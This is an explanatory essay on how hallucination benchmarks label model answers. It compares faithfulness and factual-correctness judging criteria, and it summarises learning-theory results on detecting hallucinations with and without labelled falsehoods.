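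One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, and a second labelled 300 of them. Their agreement on the shared answers was a kappa of 0.808. The annotators started from the reference answer and consulted Wikipedia or other web sources if the reference didn't settle a specific claim. They marked vague or noncommittal answers as correct unless these contradicted the reference or contained a false detail. The first annotator marked 401 answers as hallucinated and 499 as correct.

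Seven language models then judged the same answers using different prompts. The faithfulness prompt told them to flag any claim that the reference contradicted or didn't support, and to use no outside knowledge. The correctness prompt told them to flag claims that the reference explicitly contradicted or that were false in a specific detail. It also pointed out that absence from the reference is not contradiction. For four of the judges, this is how kappa with the human labels changed from the faithfulness prompt to the correctness prompt:

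| Judge | Llama-3-8B's answers | Gemma-2-9B's answers | Mistral-7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.306 → 0.779 | 0.240 → 0.766 | 0.021 → 0.619 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.530 → 0.756 | 0.498 → 0.770 | 0.194 → 0.626 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.712 → 0.764 | 0.740 → 0.764 | 0.693 → 0.706 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.370 → 0.303 | 0.227 → 0.470 | 0.278 → 0.218 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of Mistral-7B's 300 answers. It caught all 153 hallucinations, but it also flagged 144 of the 147 correct answers. Labels like these would be nearly useless for comparing detectors.

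Claude Opus 4.7 changed little because it already agreed well with the annotators under the faithfulness prompt. Valjakka and colleagues describe this as a difference in how judges interpret an ambiguous criterion, but don't identify its cause. However, the prompt seems fairly clear, and GPT-5.4's low scores may result from following it literally.

Llama-3-8B is the exception. It judged six simple test cases correctly with the correctness prompt, but then missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in Mistral-7B's answers, possibly because the prompt relies on the judge's own knowledge. A judge can't flag 1887 as the wrong founding date for Paris without some idea of the right date.

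This also complicates the comparison for the other judges, because the two prompts differ in what knowledge they let the judge use as well as in the criterion. This seems hard to avoid, since nobody can tell whether an added detail is true from a reference that doesn't mention it.

Valjakka and colleagues ruled out the explanation that the correctness prompt works better just because it is longer and includes a decision tree. They had GPT-5-mini judge all 900 answers with a short and a structured version of each prompt. Adding structure to the faithfulness prompt lowered agreement, from a kappa of 0.409 to 0.305. The two correctness prompts had kappas of 0.714 and 0.739.

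### Removing the extra details

If true additions cause the false alarms, removing them should reduce the number of false alarms. Valjakka and colleagues took the 140 answers that both annotators had marked as correct and had GPT-5.6 Sol cut each one down to its core by deleting words, without changing or adding any. People then checked that the shortened versions still gave the same answer to the question, and excluded two that didn't. The average length fell from 48.4 words to 15.6.

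With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 73 of the 138 full answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). The River Yarra answer was one of 45 that went from flagged to passed, while 4 went the other way. So the extra details explain more than half of the false alarms, but 28 answers were flagged both times.

Some additions are harder to confirm than the fact about Melbourne. Another of the 45 answers correctly says that Greek and Roman statues were painted, then describes an ancient technique called "flesh-toning". Both annotators passed the answer. A model might invent a specific name like this, and Valjakka and colleagues kept no record of when annotators looked things up, so it is unclear whether either annotator checked it.

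### Labels from older methods

Many detector benchmarks label answers without a language model, and some of these use an NLI model to check whether the reference entails the answer. Valjakka and colleagues tested an NLI model with 11 billion parameters that flagged an answer if the probability of entailment was below 0.5. It flagged all but 6 of the 401 hallucinations, but it also flagged 468 of the 499 correct answers, and its kappa ranged from 0.025 to 0.053. The formula for faithfulness predicts this result when references are a few words long and answers are a few sentences long.

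Others use ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. In the studies that Valjakka and colleagues reviewed, an answer typically counts as correct if its ROUGE-L score is above 0.3 or 0.5. The River Yarra answer has 19 words, one of which matches the reference. Its precision is therefore 1/19, its recall is 1 and its F1 score is 0.1, so it would count as a hallucination under either threshold.

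For the 900 answers, the thresholds that agreed best with the human labels were far lower, between 0.03 and 0.07. With thresholds this low, most errors were missed hallucinations, because a wrong answer can easily share a few words with the reference. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested 200 answers from a Mistral model at the common threshold of 0.3 and also found that ROUGE misses many hallucinations. Its annotators agreed with one another about as well as those in the newer study (kappa 0.799).

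### How much the experiment establishes

Some of these results are true by definition. The human labels follow the factual-correctness criterion, so any judge that applies a different criterion will disagree with them. Valjakka and colleagues acknowledge this and didn't collect human labels for faithfulness. The experiment is useful because it shows how often factual correctness and faithfulness lead to different labels on real answers.

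When references are short, answers very often contain claims that the reference doesn't support but that aren't untrue. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 778 answers, of which the main annotator considered 397 (51%) to be hallucinations. Since 45% of all the answers were hallucinations, a flagged answer was only slightly more likely than average to be one. By contrast, over 90% of the outside material in the summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied was wrong. The two figures count different things, but a gap makes sense because a news article contains most of what belongs in a one-sentence summary of it, so an addition is suspicious, whereas a reference like "Melbourne" leaves out nearly everything else a correct answer might say.

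The experiment also doesn't show that looking for contradictions with a supplied text is enough to find false claims. The annotators could look beyond the reference, and nobody knows how many of the 401 hallucinations they would have found using the reference alone. The results support factual correctness as a target. A benchmark that counts only refuted claims approximates that target but misses false claims that none of its texts contradict.

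The results may not carry over to long answers either. With the correctness prompt, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 disagreed with the main annotator on only 4–5% of answers with up to 32 tokens (words or parts of words), but on 18–19% of complete answers with 96 tokens or more. They disagreed on 20–23% of the 258 answers, out of 900, that a length limit had cut off. Longer answers contain more claims to check, and a single false claim fails the whole answer.

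### Separating refuted claims from unsettled ones

A benchmark can report refuted and unsettled claims separately instead of choosing between two labels. *LLMpedia* does this for encyclopedia articles that GPT-5-mini wrote without looking anything up. The model wrote first about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then about the subjects its articles linked to, and produced about a million articles. A second model extracted up to ten claims from each sampled article and compared them with the Wikipedia article on the same subject.

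As in FEVER, a source refutes a claim only if it makes a positive statement that is incompatible with the claim. If an article says a school opened in 1920, a source that dates its founding to 1850 refutes this, while a source that describes only the school's location and art courses is "insufficient". Even a note that there is "no mention" of influence from the Bauhaus, the German art school, doesn't refute a claim that it influenced the curriculum.

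The results depend heavily on this distinction:

| Links from the first article | Subjects found in Wikipedia | Supported | Refuted | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (only ten articles) | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random sample of all articles | 56.7% | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

If every unsupported claim counts as a hallucination, GPT-5-mini's error rate rises from 6% at one link to 44% at six, which makes the model look very unreliable on obscure subjects. Counting only refuted claims gives a rate of 2% at one link and 1% at six.

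*LLMpedia* attributes the decline in supported claims to gaps in the evidence and concludes that the model doesn't make more false statements on obscure subjects. The first part has some support, since only 13.3% of the claims about 1,000 of the most edited Wikipedia subjects were unsettled. But the conclusion goes further than the paper's own rule allows, because a lack of evidence doesn't indicate whether a claim is true or false. If a third of the unsettled claims at six links were false, the error rate there would be about 15%, and the table doesn't rule that out.

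*Music Hallucination in Audio-Language Models* (2026) follows a similar rule for models that describe music. Its reference captions mention only the most noticeable features of a clip, so a claim about tempo isn't a hallucination just because the caption leaves tempo out. Each claim $c$ about a clip with evidence $E_x$ gets one of three values:

$$h(c;E_x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } E_x \text{ contradicts } c\\ 0 & \text{if } E_x \text{ supports } c \text{ or is compatible with it}\\ \bot & \text{if } E_x \text{ is insufficient for a reliable judgment}\end{cases}$$

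The hallucination rate then leaves out the undetermined claims altogether. The same calculation would raise *LLMpedia*'s error rate for the random sample from 1.2% to about 3%. Leaving them out is reasonable, but it means two benchmarks that both count only contradictions can report different rates for the same output.

### Contradiction and fabrication as separate tasks

Separate labels also let researchers compare how well detectors find each kind of error. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested the general-purpose model GPT-6 Sol and five decision models, which choose a verdict from a fixed list and attach a probability to it. One task was to find factual contradictions, such as an answer that 19 countries used the euro when the correct number was 20. The instructions for this task excluded claims that were merely unsupported or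 hard to verify. Another task was to find fabrications and other unverifiable claims, such as a "chromoflare device" in a list of important inventions.

For both tasks, the models saw the question and the answer but no evidence. Their score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated answers they flagged and the share of clean answers they passed. On HADTest, a dataset in which GPT-4o inserted the errors, all six models scored 12 to 18 percentage points higher on fabrications than on contradictions. GPT-6 Sol, for example, scored 92.6% on fabrications and 80.4% on contradictions. On FAVABench, which contains errors that ChatGPT and Llama models made themselves, GPT-6 Sol scored 68.4% and 67.3%, and three of the other five models did worse on fabrications than on contradictions.

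So neither kind of error is clearly easier to detect in general. A made-up gadget may be easier to spot than the fabrications models produce unprompted. FAVABench's fabrication category also includes subjective statements, which are a different problem. Still, a single combined score would have hidden the large gap on HADTest.

Liu, Xue and colleagues combined the two kinds of error in a third task, where a claim fails if it conflicts with a supplied text or lacks support in it. GPT-6 Sol and a decision model from Perplexity both had a balanced accuracy of 82.7%, but GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% of the hallucinated responses and flagged 28.8% of the clean ones, while Perplexity's model missed 31.5% and flagged 3.2%. Because the task uses one label for both kinds of error, readers can't tell whether the missed errors were contradictions or unsupported additions.

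### When faithfulness is the right target

Valjakka and colleagues limit their argument to open-ended question answering. They accept that faithfulness is often the right target for summaries and for answers drawn from retrieved documents. A reader of the TechCorp summary, for example, will assume that the figure of 40,000 employees comes from the news item, so the summary misrepresents its source even if the figure is correct.

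A lawyer who cites a court decision in support of a claim needs the decision to contain that point. *When Citations Mislead?* tested seven language models on checking legal claims against the decisions cited for them. The models wrongly accepted 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of those that it didn't address. A benchmark that scored only contradictions would leave out the second kind of claim, which these models were more likely to accept wrongly.

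## What learning theory says about negative examples

Refuted claims may also be useful because a detector needs falsehoods to learn from. Learning theorists call a statement shown to a learner with the label "false" a *negative example*. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) proved in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that a detector trained only on true statements can succeed only under restrictive conditions. It can always succeed if it also sees every false statement, correctly labelled.

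### A game with possible worlds

The theorems are about a game between a detector and an adversary. Both know a list of possible worlds $L_1, L_2, \ldots$, which may be infinite. Each world is the set of statements that are true in it. The adversary secretly picks one world, $K$, as the real one, and a set $G$ of statements the language model can output. The model hallucinates if $G$ contains any statement outside $K$.

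At each step, the adversary reveals a true statement. It can choose the order and repeat itself, but it has to reveal every statement in $K$ eventually. The detector may ask whether particular statements belong to $G$ or to any world on the list, and then it guesses whether the model hallucinates. It gets no feedback. If $d_t$ is the guess at step $t$, with 1 meaning "no hallucination", the detector succeeds if there is some finite step $t^*$ such that

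$$d_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } G\subseteq K\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{for all } t>t^*$$

The detector doesn't have to determine when it has reached $t^*$. A list of worlds allows detection if a single detector succeeds for every $K$ on the list, every $G$ and every order of revealing the statements.

Karbasi and colleagues adapted this game from *identification in the limit*, which E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967. Gold's game has no $G$, and the learner has to name $K$ itself. His "worlds" were languages, meaning sets of sentences, and he was partly interested in how children learn to speak, according to Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*. Gold showed that if the learner sees only sentences that belong to the language, some simple-looking collections of languages are impossible to identify. If it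 sees every possible sentence, labelled as belonging or not, it can identify any language on a countable list.

### A clock that may never stop

A small example shows the difficulty. Let statement $n$ be "this clock will run for at least $n$ days". If the clock stops after exactly $n$ days, statements 1 to $n$ are true. If it runs forever, all of them are true. The possible worlds are $\{1\}$, $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,2,3\}$ and so on, and the set of all natural numbers, $\mathbb{N}$. The model asserts every statement, so $G=\mathbb{N}$, and it hallucinates unless the clock runs forever.

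An adversary can defeat any detector that receives only true statements. It first reveals statement 1 repeatedly. This would be a complete list of the truths in world $\{1\}$, where the model hallucinates, so a working detector must eventually guess "hallucinates". Once it does, the adversary switches to repeating statement 2. The sequence now fits world $\{1,2\}$, where the model also hallucinates, so the detector must eventually make the same guess again. The adversary then moves on to statement 3, and so on.

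Over the whole game, the adversary reveals every number. The real world is therefore $\mathbb{N}$ and the model doesn't hallucinate, but the detector has guessed infinitely many times that it does. A detector can avoid this only if, at some number $n$, it stops guessing "hallucinates" for good, and then it fails in the world where the clock stops after $n$ days.

One labelled falsehood is enough for the detector to identify a hallucinating model. If statement 12 is labelled false, the clock will stop and the model has asserted something untrue, so the detector can guess "hallucinates" from then on. If the clock runs forever, there are no falsehoods to label, and a detector that guesses "no hallucination" by default is right from the first step.

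In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which collections of worlds a learner can identify from true statements alone. Every world $L_i$ in the collection must have a *tell-tale*, a finite set $T_i$ of its statements such that no strictly smaller world in the collection also contains $T_i$. In the clock example, the world $\{1,\ldots,n\}$ has the tell-tale $\{n\}$, because every world that contains $n$ also contains all the smaller numbers. But $\mathbb{N}$ has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers has a largest member $m$, and the smaller world $\{1,\ldots,m\}$ contains it.

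Some infinite lists of worlds are easier. If world $i$ consists of the multiples of $i$, the smallest number revealed so far will eventually be $i$, the right answer.

### Detecting hallucinations is as hard as identifying the truth

Karbasi and colleagues show in Theorem 2.1 that a countable list of worlds allows detection from true statements exactly when it allows identification from them. They prove this by converting each kind of algorithm into the other.

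Suppose first that an identifier is available. The detector passes each revealed statement to the identifier, which returns a guess about which world is real. At step $t$, the detector also checks the first $t$ statements in a fixed list of all statements. If any of these belongs to $G$ but not to the guessed world, it guesses "hallucinates". The identifier settles on $K$ after finitely many steps. From then on, the detector never guesses "hallucinates" for a model whose outputs are all true, and if the model has any false output, the check eventually reaches it.

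The other direction assumes a working detector and treats each possible world as if it were a model's output. At step $t$, the identifier takes the first $t$ worlds on the list and drops those that lack a statement already revealed as true. It runs a copy of the detector on each remaining world, with that world in place of $G$, and guesses the first one on the list that passes.

Some of the worlds that come before $K$ on the list lack a true statement, and the identifier drops them once the adversary reveals that statement. The others contain all of $K$ plus something false, so no true statement can rule them out. But a model that output such a world would be hallucinating, so the detector will eventually reject it. Only finitely many worlds come before $K$, so all of them are gone after a finite time. $K$ itself stays consistent with everything revealed and eventually passes the detector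 for good, so it becomes the identifier's final guess.

Producing true statements is easier than detecting false ones. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that for any countable list of infinite worlds, an algorithm that is given only true statements can eventually produce new true statements without further errors. The algorithm can avoid errors by keeping to a narrow subset of the true statements, whereas a detector has to judge whatever the model outputs.

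### With labelled falsehoods

In the second game, the adversary lists all statements and correctly labels each one true or false. Detection is then possible for every countable list of worlds (Theorem 2.3).

At each step, the detector checks whether any statement labeled "false" so far belongs to $G$. If so, it guesses "hallucinates". Otherwise it guesses "no hallucination".

- If $G\subseteq K$, a statement labelled "false" is outside $K$ and so outside $G$. The detector never finds a match, and its guess is right at every step.
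- If $G\not\subseteq K$, some statement $x$ is in $G$ but not in $K$. Since every statement appears eventually, $x$ appears at some step with the label "false". From that step on, the detector guesses "hallucinates", which is right.

This detector looks up the model's outputs in a complete catalogue of falsehoods. It doesn't use the true statements, or even the list of possible worlds. True statements can't replace the falsehoods because a single false output proves that a model hallucinates, while no finite number of true outputs proves that it doesn't.

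### From the theorems to a benchmark

It's tempting to conclude that benchmarks should consist of refuted claims. The theorems give only weak support for this, for several reasons.

The theorems about negative examples concern what a detector learns from, whereas a benchmark tests a detector that has already been trained. Researchers do train detectors on refuted claims, as Chen and colleagues did with FactCHD, and the theorems are a reason to include falsehoods in such training data. No theorem is needed to justify including false claims in a benchmark, because nobody can measure what share of them a detector catches without giving it some.

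The impossibility result also depends on judging an entire model at once. A detector that has to judge only a single claim can answer "false" until the claim appears among the revealed truths, and "true" from then on. A true claim eventually appears and a false one never does, so the answers end up right for any list of worlds, without any negative examples. The same method works for any finite number of claims. It amounts to making the closed-world assumption provisionally, and it would be a terrible detector in practice, since it rejects every true claim until that claim appears, which could take arbitrarily long. But it shows that the first theorem doesn't rule out sorting individual claims, which is the task most benchmarks set. The theorem rules out a general method for establishing whether a model *ever* hallucinates, and current language models are already known to do so.

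The possibility result has a different weakness, because it requires a complete catalogue of falsehoods. In the terms used for labelling rules, the labels must be sound and have 100% coverage. A catalogue made from refuting evidence will leave out many falsehoods, such as those about the invented bookshop in Hong Kong.

If some falsehoods never appear among the labelled examples, the look-up strategy still raises no false alarms, but it can miss errors forever. Suppose the clock stops after 7 days, the model asserts statements 1 to 10, and the only falsehood ever labelled is statement 100. Statements 8, 9 and 10 are false but will never be in the catalogue, so the strategy will keep passing the model.

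A learner that uses the list of worlds can do better. Once it knows that statement 100 is false, it can rule out a clock that runs forever. All the remaining worlds are finite, and the largest number revealed as true will eventually be 7. The learner can then work out that 8 is false, even though nobody has labelled it.

This inference depends on how the worlds are related. If we add a second clock, whose running time is unrelated to the first's, and nobody ever labels a falsehood about it, the adversary can use the original trick with the second clock, however many falsehoods about the first the detector has been given. So the important question for a real detector is whether the falsehoods it was trained on are informative about other falsehoods, and the theorem's assumptions rule out this problem.

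Karbasi and colleagues also assume that every statement is plainly true or false, the training data contains no errors, the model receives no prompts, and the detector has unlimited time and computing power. They argue that an impossibility result in such favourable conditions is a strong sign of difficulty in practice. That argument is reasonable for the first theorem, at least for the task it describes. But the same simplifications make the second theorem harder to apply in practice, because a method that works in ideal conditions may fail in ordinary ones.

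They nevertheless conclude that expert feedback with negative examples is "fundamentally necessary" for detection, which is a stronger claim than their theorems support. The theorems show that true statements alone are sometimes insufficient and that a complete set of labelled falsehoods is sufficient, so other kinds of help might also work.

### Missing and mistaken labels

Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs and whether detection is still possible if some labels are wrong. A single wrong label can make the look-up strategy fail. If a true statement that the model outputs is labelled "false", the detector will keep reporting that the model hallucinates, no matter how many more examples it receives.

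No strategy can always recover from even one wrong label if each statement appears only once. If the clock stops after 7 days but statement 8 is labelled "true", the detector receives the same labels as it would if the clock stopped after 8 days with every label correct, so it cannot determine whether a model that asserts statements 1 to 8 is hallucinating. If every statement kept reappearing with a new label, and only finitely many labels were ever wrong, the detector could use the majority label for each statement.

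*Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) lists related work on identification, going back to the 1980s, in which the learner's examples include wrong items or leave out right ones. One model from 1994 allows infinitely many errors but limits their density.

In other work, the learner receives only some of the falsehoods. In *Learning Languages from Positive Data and Negative Counterexamples*, Jain and Kinber study a learner that sees all the truths but receives a falsehood only when its current guess includes one. In the clock example, a learner that guessed "the clock runs for ever" might receive statement 12 as a counterexample, which would be enough. But Jain and Kinber prove that for some collections, such counterexamples can't replace a full set of labels. Their later survey, *Negative Data in Learning Languages* (2007), also covers learning from a finite set of carefully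 chosen negative examples.

*Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent results. Its learner sees pairs of statements, one true and one false, without being told which is which. Every true statement must appear in some pair, but some false ones may never appear. FEVER's method of altering a true claim can produce pairs like this, but FEVER also supplies the labels.

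Hiding the labels can make the falsehoods useless. Suppose the true statements are $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ in one world and $b_1, b_2, \ldots$ in another, with no overlap. A learner could tell the worlds apart from a single true statement, but never from the unlabelled pairs $\{a_1,b_1\}, \{a_2,b_2\}, \ldots$ alone, because these fit both worlds equally well. Li, Jiang and colleagues prove that, when the data contains no errors, every collection a learner can identify from such pairs is also identifiable from true statements alone, but some collections identifiable from true statements can't be identified from the pairs.

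Pairs can be better than lists of truths when the data contain errors. Suppose each world in a collection has exactly one false statement. If a list of truths may contain one mistake, then a list of all statements fits every world, and identification is impossible. With pairs, every uncorrupted pair must include the false statement, and corrupted pairs can be recognized because they lack it. A learner that counts how many pairs lack each statement will succeed despite any finite number of corrupted pairs, without knowing the number in advance. This learner can then serve as a detector, because the first half of the proof of Theorem 2.1 works with any identifier, whatever examples it learns from.

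This robustness fails if the number of corrupted pairs may grow without bound, even as slowly as $\log\log n$ after $n$ pairs, because an adversary can then make any two worlds indistinguishable. A constant error rate, however low, makes the number of corrupted pairs grow much faster than that. But an adversary doesn't choose benchmark labels, and random mistakes are much easier to average out, so this limit has little bearing on datasets like FEVER.

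Karbasi and colleagues also suggest replacing the all-or-nothing verdict with a more practical test of whether the share of hallucinations exceeds some threshold. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) take a similar step for generating statements, though not for detecting false ones. They allow an algorithm to keep making errors forever as long as its error rate stays below a given limit. They also point out that an algorithm can game such a rate by repeating correct statements more often than incorrect ones. Its error rate can then be low even if a large share of the distinct statements it produces are false.

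### Classification errors and generation errors

Kalai and colleagues connect the two tasks in another way, by using how badly a model classifies statements as valid or invalid to derive a lower limit on how often it generates errors.

They divide a finite set of plausible statements into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$. The model assigns a probability $\hat p(x)$ to each statement $x$, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to $E$. To turn the model into a classifier, they count a statement as accepted if $\hat p(x)>1/|E|$. They test this classifier on a mixture that is half valid statements from the training distribution $p$ and half errors drawn uniformly at random. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its misclassification rate ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid"), then

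$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in the training distribution.

The proof considers the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier accepts an error, the model generates that error with probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice its $1/(2|E|)$ share of the test mixture. If it rejects valid statements, the model's total probability for all rejected statements must still be within $\delta$ of the training distribution's. Each valid statement among them has probability at most $1/|E|$, so together they have at most $|V|/|E|$, and the rest must go to errors.

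When the model answers questions, the ratio $|V|/|E|$ becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. Suppose a model has memorised the birthdays of 80% of the people it's asked about and picks one of 365 dates at random for the rest. Each question has one valid answer and 364 wrong ones. For the 20% of people the model doesn't know, the classifier rejects the correct date because the model gives it a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier makes no other mistakes. Valid answers are half of the mixture, so the misclassification rate is 10%. With $\delta=0$, the inequality gives an error rate of at least 19.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 19.9%.

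Kalai and colleagues assume that the training data contains no errors, so they expect higher error rates in practice. They also expect $\delta$ to be small after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text, because otherwise simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve the fit. Later training can make $\delta$ larger. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated.

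Calibration also explains why this result is consistent with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's. Their algorithm can limit its output to a tiny part of the truth, while a model that imitates its training data has to cover birthdays it has seen once or never. For arbitrary facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate after pretraining is at least about the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. The bound is approximate because it includes a correction that shrinks slowly, from roughly 12 percentage points with a million training examples to 0.5 with a billion.

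The inequality doesn't predict how well a separate detector will do, because the classifier in it is the model itself and the errors in its test are random, whereas a real detector has to catch the errors that models tend to make. Also, although bad classification implies frequent errors, good classification doesn't guarantee that errors will be rare.

The birthdays show how little a learner can gain from a negative example. One false statement about the clock settled what no number of true ones could, but learning that a stranger was not born on August 29 leaves 364 possible dates and does not help with anyone else's birthday. A learner that saw only false statements would need 364 of them to work out one person's birthday, whereas a single true statement would be enough.

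## The case for counting unsupported claims too

A model might support a point about sleep and memory by citing a 2017 journal article that doesn't exist. A fact-checker will usually find no text that contradicts the citation, as with the invented bookshop in Hong Kong. Invented people, papers, court cases and events are typical hallucinations, and a benchmark made only of refuted claims leaves most of them out.

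People who want to count unsupported claims can accept Valjakka and colleagues' finding that faithfulness labels flag many correct answers, and still object that a test limited to refuted claims covers only part of the problem. The objection is more serious if there are many false claims that no text contradicts.

### How fact-checkers refute claims that nobody has denied

*Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) examines how professional fact-checkers refute false claims that no existing text contradicts. One such claim was that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Reputable sources would probably have reported this if it were true, but because it was false they had nothing to report, and no text before the fact-check stated that vaccine production would spare the sharks. The fact-checkers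 instead refuted the claim's underlying assumption that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

Glockner and colleagues took 100 false or mostly false claims, half from PolitiFact and half from Snopes. They set aside 25 that depended on things like manipulated images or scam websites, and worked out the main strategy that fact-checkers had used on each of the other 75:

| Strategy | Example | Claims | Share |
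|---|---|---|---|
| Find evidence that contradicts the claim itself | An interview transcript refutes the claim that nobody ever asked Ron DeSantis about the coronavirus | 20 | 27% |
| Rebut the reasoning behind the claim | The tax law behind a claim about government "spying" on bank accounts doesn't support it | 35 | 47% |
| Show that the claim comes from an unreliable source | The story that a terrorist was Barack Obama's cousin came from a satirical article | 14 | 19% |
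| Point out that no trusted evidence supports the claim | | 5 | 7% |
| Rely entirely on experts | | 1 | 1% |

Fact-checkers had directly contradicting evidence for only about a quarter of the 75 claims. For 49 of them, they needed what Glockner and colleagues call a *source guarantee*, meaning they had to know that the claim was based on the document they were using. A tax law that never mentions spying doesn't refute the claim that the government will spy on people. It is useful only to a fact-checker who knows the claimant relied on that law, and finding this out usually means tracing the claim back to where it first appeared.

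These figures cover rumours that journalists thought worth checking, and model errors may be quite different. If a model gives the wrong opening year for a bridge, plenty of texts will contradict it. But a model's claim often comes without any source or reasoning for a fact-checker to challenge, so the strategies that worked for most of the rumours may not be available. The 27% is therefore a poor estimate of how many model errors are refutable, but it does show that a large share of false claims can have no text that contradicts them.

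### Refutations written after the fact

Glockner and colleagues require the evidence in a realistic fact-checking dataset to be *sufficient*, so that a person could reach the verdict from it, and *unleaked*, so that it contains nothing that became available only after somebody had checked the claim. In six of the 16 datasets they surveyed, the false claims were altered versions of true ones or came from a game or from reworded search queries, which practically ensured that counter-evidence existed. The other ten used real misinformation, and none met both requirements. The evidence was leaked in two, insufficient in five, and both in three.

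Even the documents that fact-checkers cite often don't show whether a claim is true when read on their own. In one of the surveyed datasets, annotators read excerpts that fact-checkers had chosen for their articles and found that 45.5% neither supported nor refuted the claim.

The largest dataset in the group with both problems, MultiFC, takes its claims from 26 fact-checking organisations and its evidence from Google searches. Glockner and colleagues checked the evidence for 16,244 false or misleading claims, looking for web addresses of fact-checking sites and telltale words such as "hoax". They found apparent leaks for 69.7% of the claims. They also read the evidence for 100 claims without any such match. Only 15 of these had refuting evidence that didn't come from a fact-check, while 40 had evidence that supported the false claim. For 35 of those 40, the supporting evidence was misinformation.

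To test whether models exploit the leaks, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict PolitiFact's ratings from the search results alone, without the claim. It got 59% right when the results included a detected leak and 23% when they didn't. Adding the claim raised these figures only to 59.3% and 26%, so the model was mostly relying on other people's verdicts. The two groups contained different claims, which could have distorted the comparison, but when the researchers tested the model on the same claims with each kind of result, most scores were still nearly twice as high with the leaked ones. For Snopes claims, where "false" is by far the most common rating, the same check showed little overall difference.

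Schlichtkrull and colleagues designed AVeriTeC partly in response to these problems, but their date limit on searches can't produce refuting evidence where none existed. This lack of evidence matters more for detectors than for dataset builders, because a detector in use checks a claim seconds after a model makes it, and no journalist will ever write about most of these claims.

### Finding text that contradicts expectations

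A search may also miss a refuting text that exists. Many search systems use language models trained on large amounts of ordinary text, which might favour familiar statements over unfamiliar ones. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called CoverageBench-Negate to test this.

The dataset started with 284 search topics and, for each topic, a list of facts that a good set of results should cover. A language model wrote a contradictory version of every fact, then edited documents to support the new version while leaving the rest unchanged. For example, a sentence stating that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" became one stating that it "often remains elevated". This produced 63,372 pairs of original and edited documents. Two people checked 120 of the pairs. One judged 90% of the new facts to be genuine contradictions,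 and the other judged 78% to be.

The researchers added the edited documents to the collection and the new facts to the list, then measured how many of a topic's facts the top 20 results covered. Coverage fell by 0.145 for BM25, an older method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, and by about 0.18 for two dense retrievers, which compare numerical representations of meaning. Part of the fall is probably because the list of facts had nearly doubled while the number of results counted stayed at 20.

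Comparing the two documents in each pair is more informative. Where the edit changed less than 2% of the text, BM25 scored the original higher in 84% of pairs, while the two dense retrievers did so in 58% and 56%. Abrishamchian and colleagues conclude that BM25 is better at telling the documents apart. But BM25 has no knowledge of the world, and its tendency to rank the edited version lower would hurt a searcher who needed that version. The dense retrievers split nearly evenly, so they showed little sign of scoring familiar statements higher. A near-even split is still a problem for fact-checking, because a search may well return the text that agrees with a false claim and leave out the one that refutes it.

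Abrishamchian and colleagues didn't check that the new facts contradict what the retrievers had learned, so the benchmark can't yet show whether prior learning biases a search. It does show that a detector's failure to find refuting evidence is only weak evidence that none exists.

### When absence refutes a claim

As with an airline's passenger list, the lack of any mention is enough to refute a claim if the source is complete. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, give a precise rule for this. Let $S(q)$ be the range of things a question asks about and $S(E)$ the range that the evidence $E$ covers. If nothing in $E$ supports a "yes", then the right answer is

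$$\begin{cases}\text{no} & \text{if } E \text{ is complete for } S(E) \text{ and } S(q)\subseteq S(E)\\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In their example, the question is whether any paper at a conference had a title containing "calibrated retrieval". The answer is no if the phrase is missing from the official index of all the conference's papers, but unknown if it is missing from the top 20 results of a keyword search. The answer is also unknown if the index covers only the main track, because the paper could have been in another track.

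Min and colleagues tested three fairly small models, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 5,000 artificial examples. With a plain prompt, the models answered "no" to 37%, 76% and 41% of the questions whose answer was unknown. Stating the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced these rates to 28%, 25% and 12%. The hardest incomplete sources were those the model had to recognize as incomplete from the kind of source, and no model got more than 28% of these right under the four main prompts. A detector that answers "no" when the answer is unknown will label claims as refuted when the source merely lacks the information to settle them.

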